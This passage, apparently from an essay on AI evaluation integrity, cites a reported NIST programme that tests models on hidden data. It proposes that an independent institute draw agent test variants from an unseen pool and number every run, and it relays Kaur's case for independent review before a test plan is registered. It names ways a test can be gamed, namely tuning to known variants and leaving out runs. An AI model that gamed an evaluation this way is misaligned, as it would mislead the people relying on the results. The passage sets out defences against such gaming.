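An outside body can also take over the part of the test that is easiest to manipulate. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 NIST started a programme that evaluates models on hidden data in a closed environment, mainly to keep test data out of training. It will start with models that process both images and text. For the database test, an institute could similarly draw the 314 variants from a pool that the developer has never seen, after the developer registers its plan, and number each run before it starts. The developer couldn't then tune the agent to the variants, and a missing number would reveal an omitted run.

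Kaur recommends independent evaluation because better methods don't remove a developer's conflict of interest. Kaur also thinks the evaluator should judge whether the design can support the claim. This judgement is most useful before registration, when the developer can still change the number of runs, the positive control or the claim.
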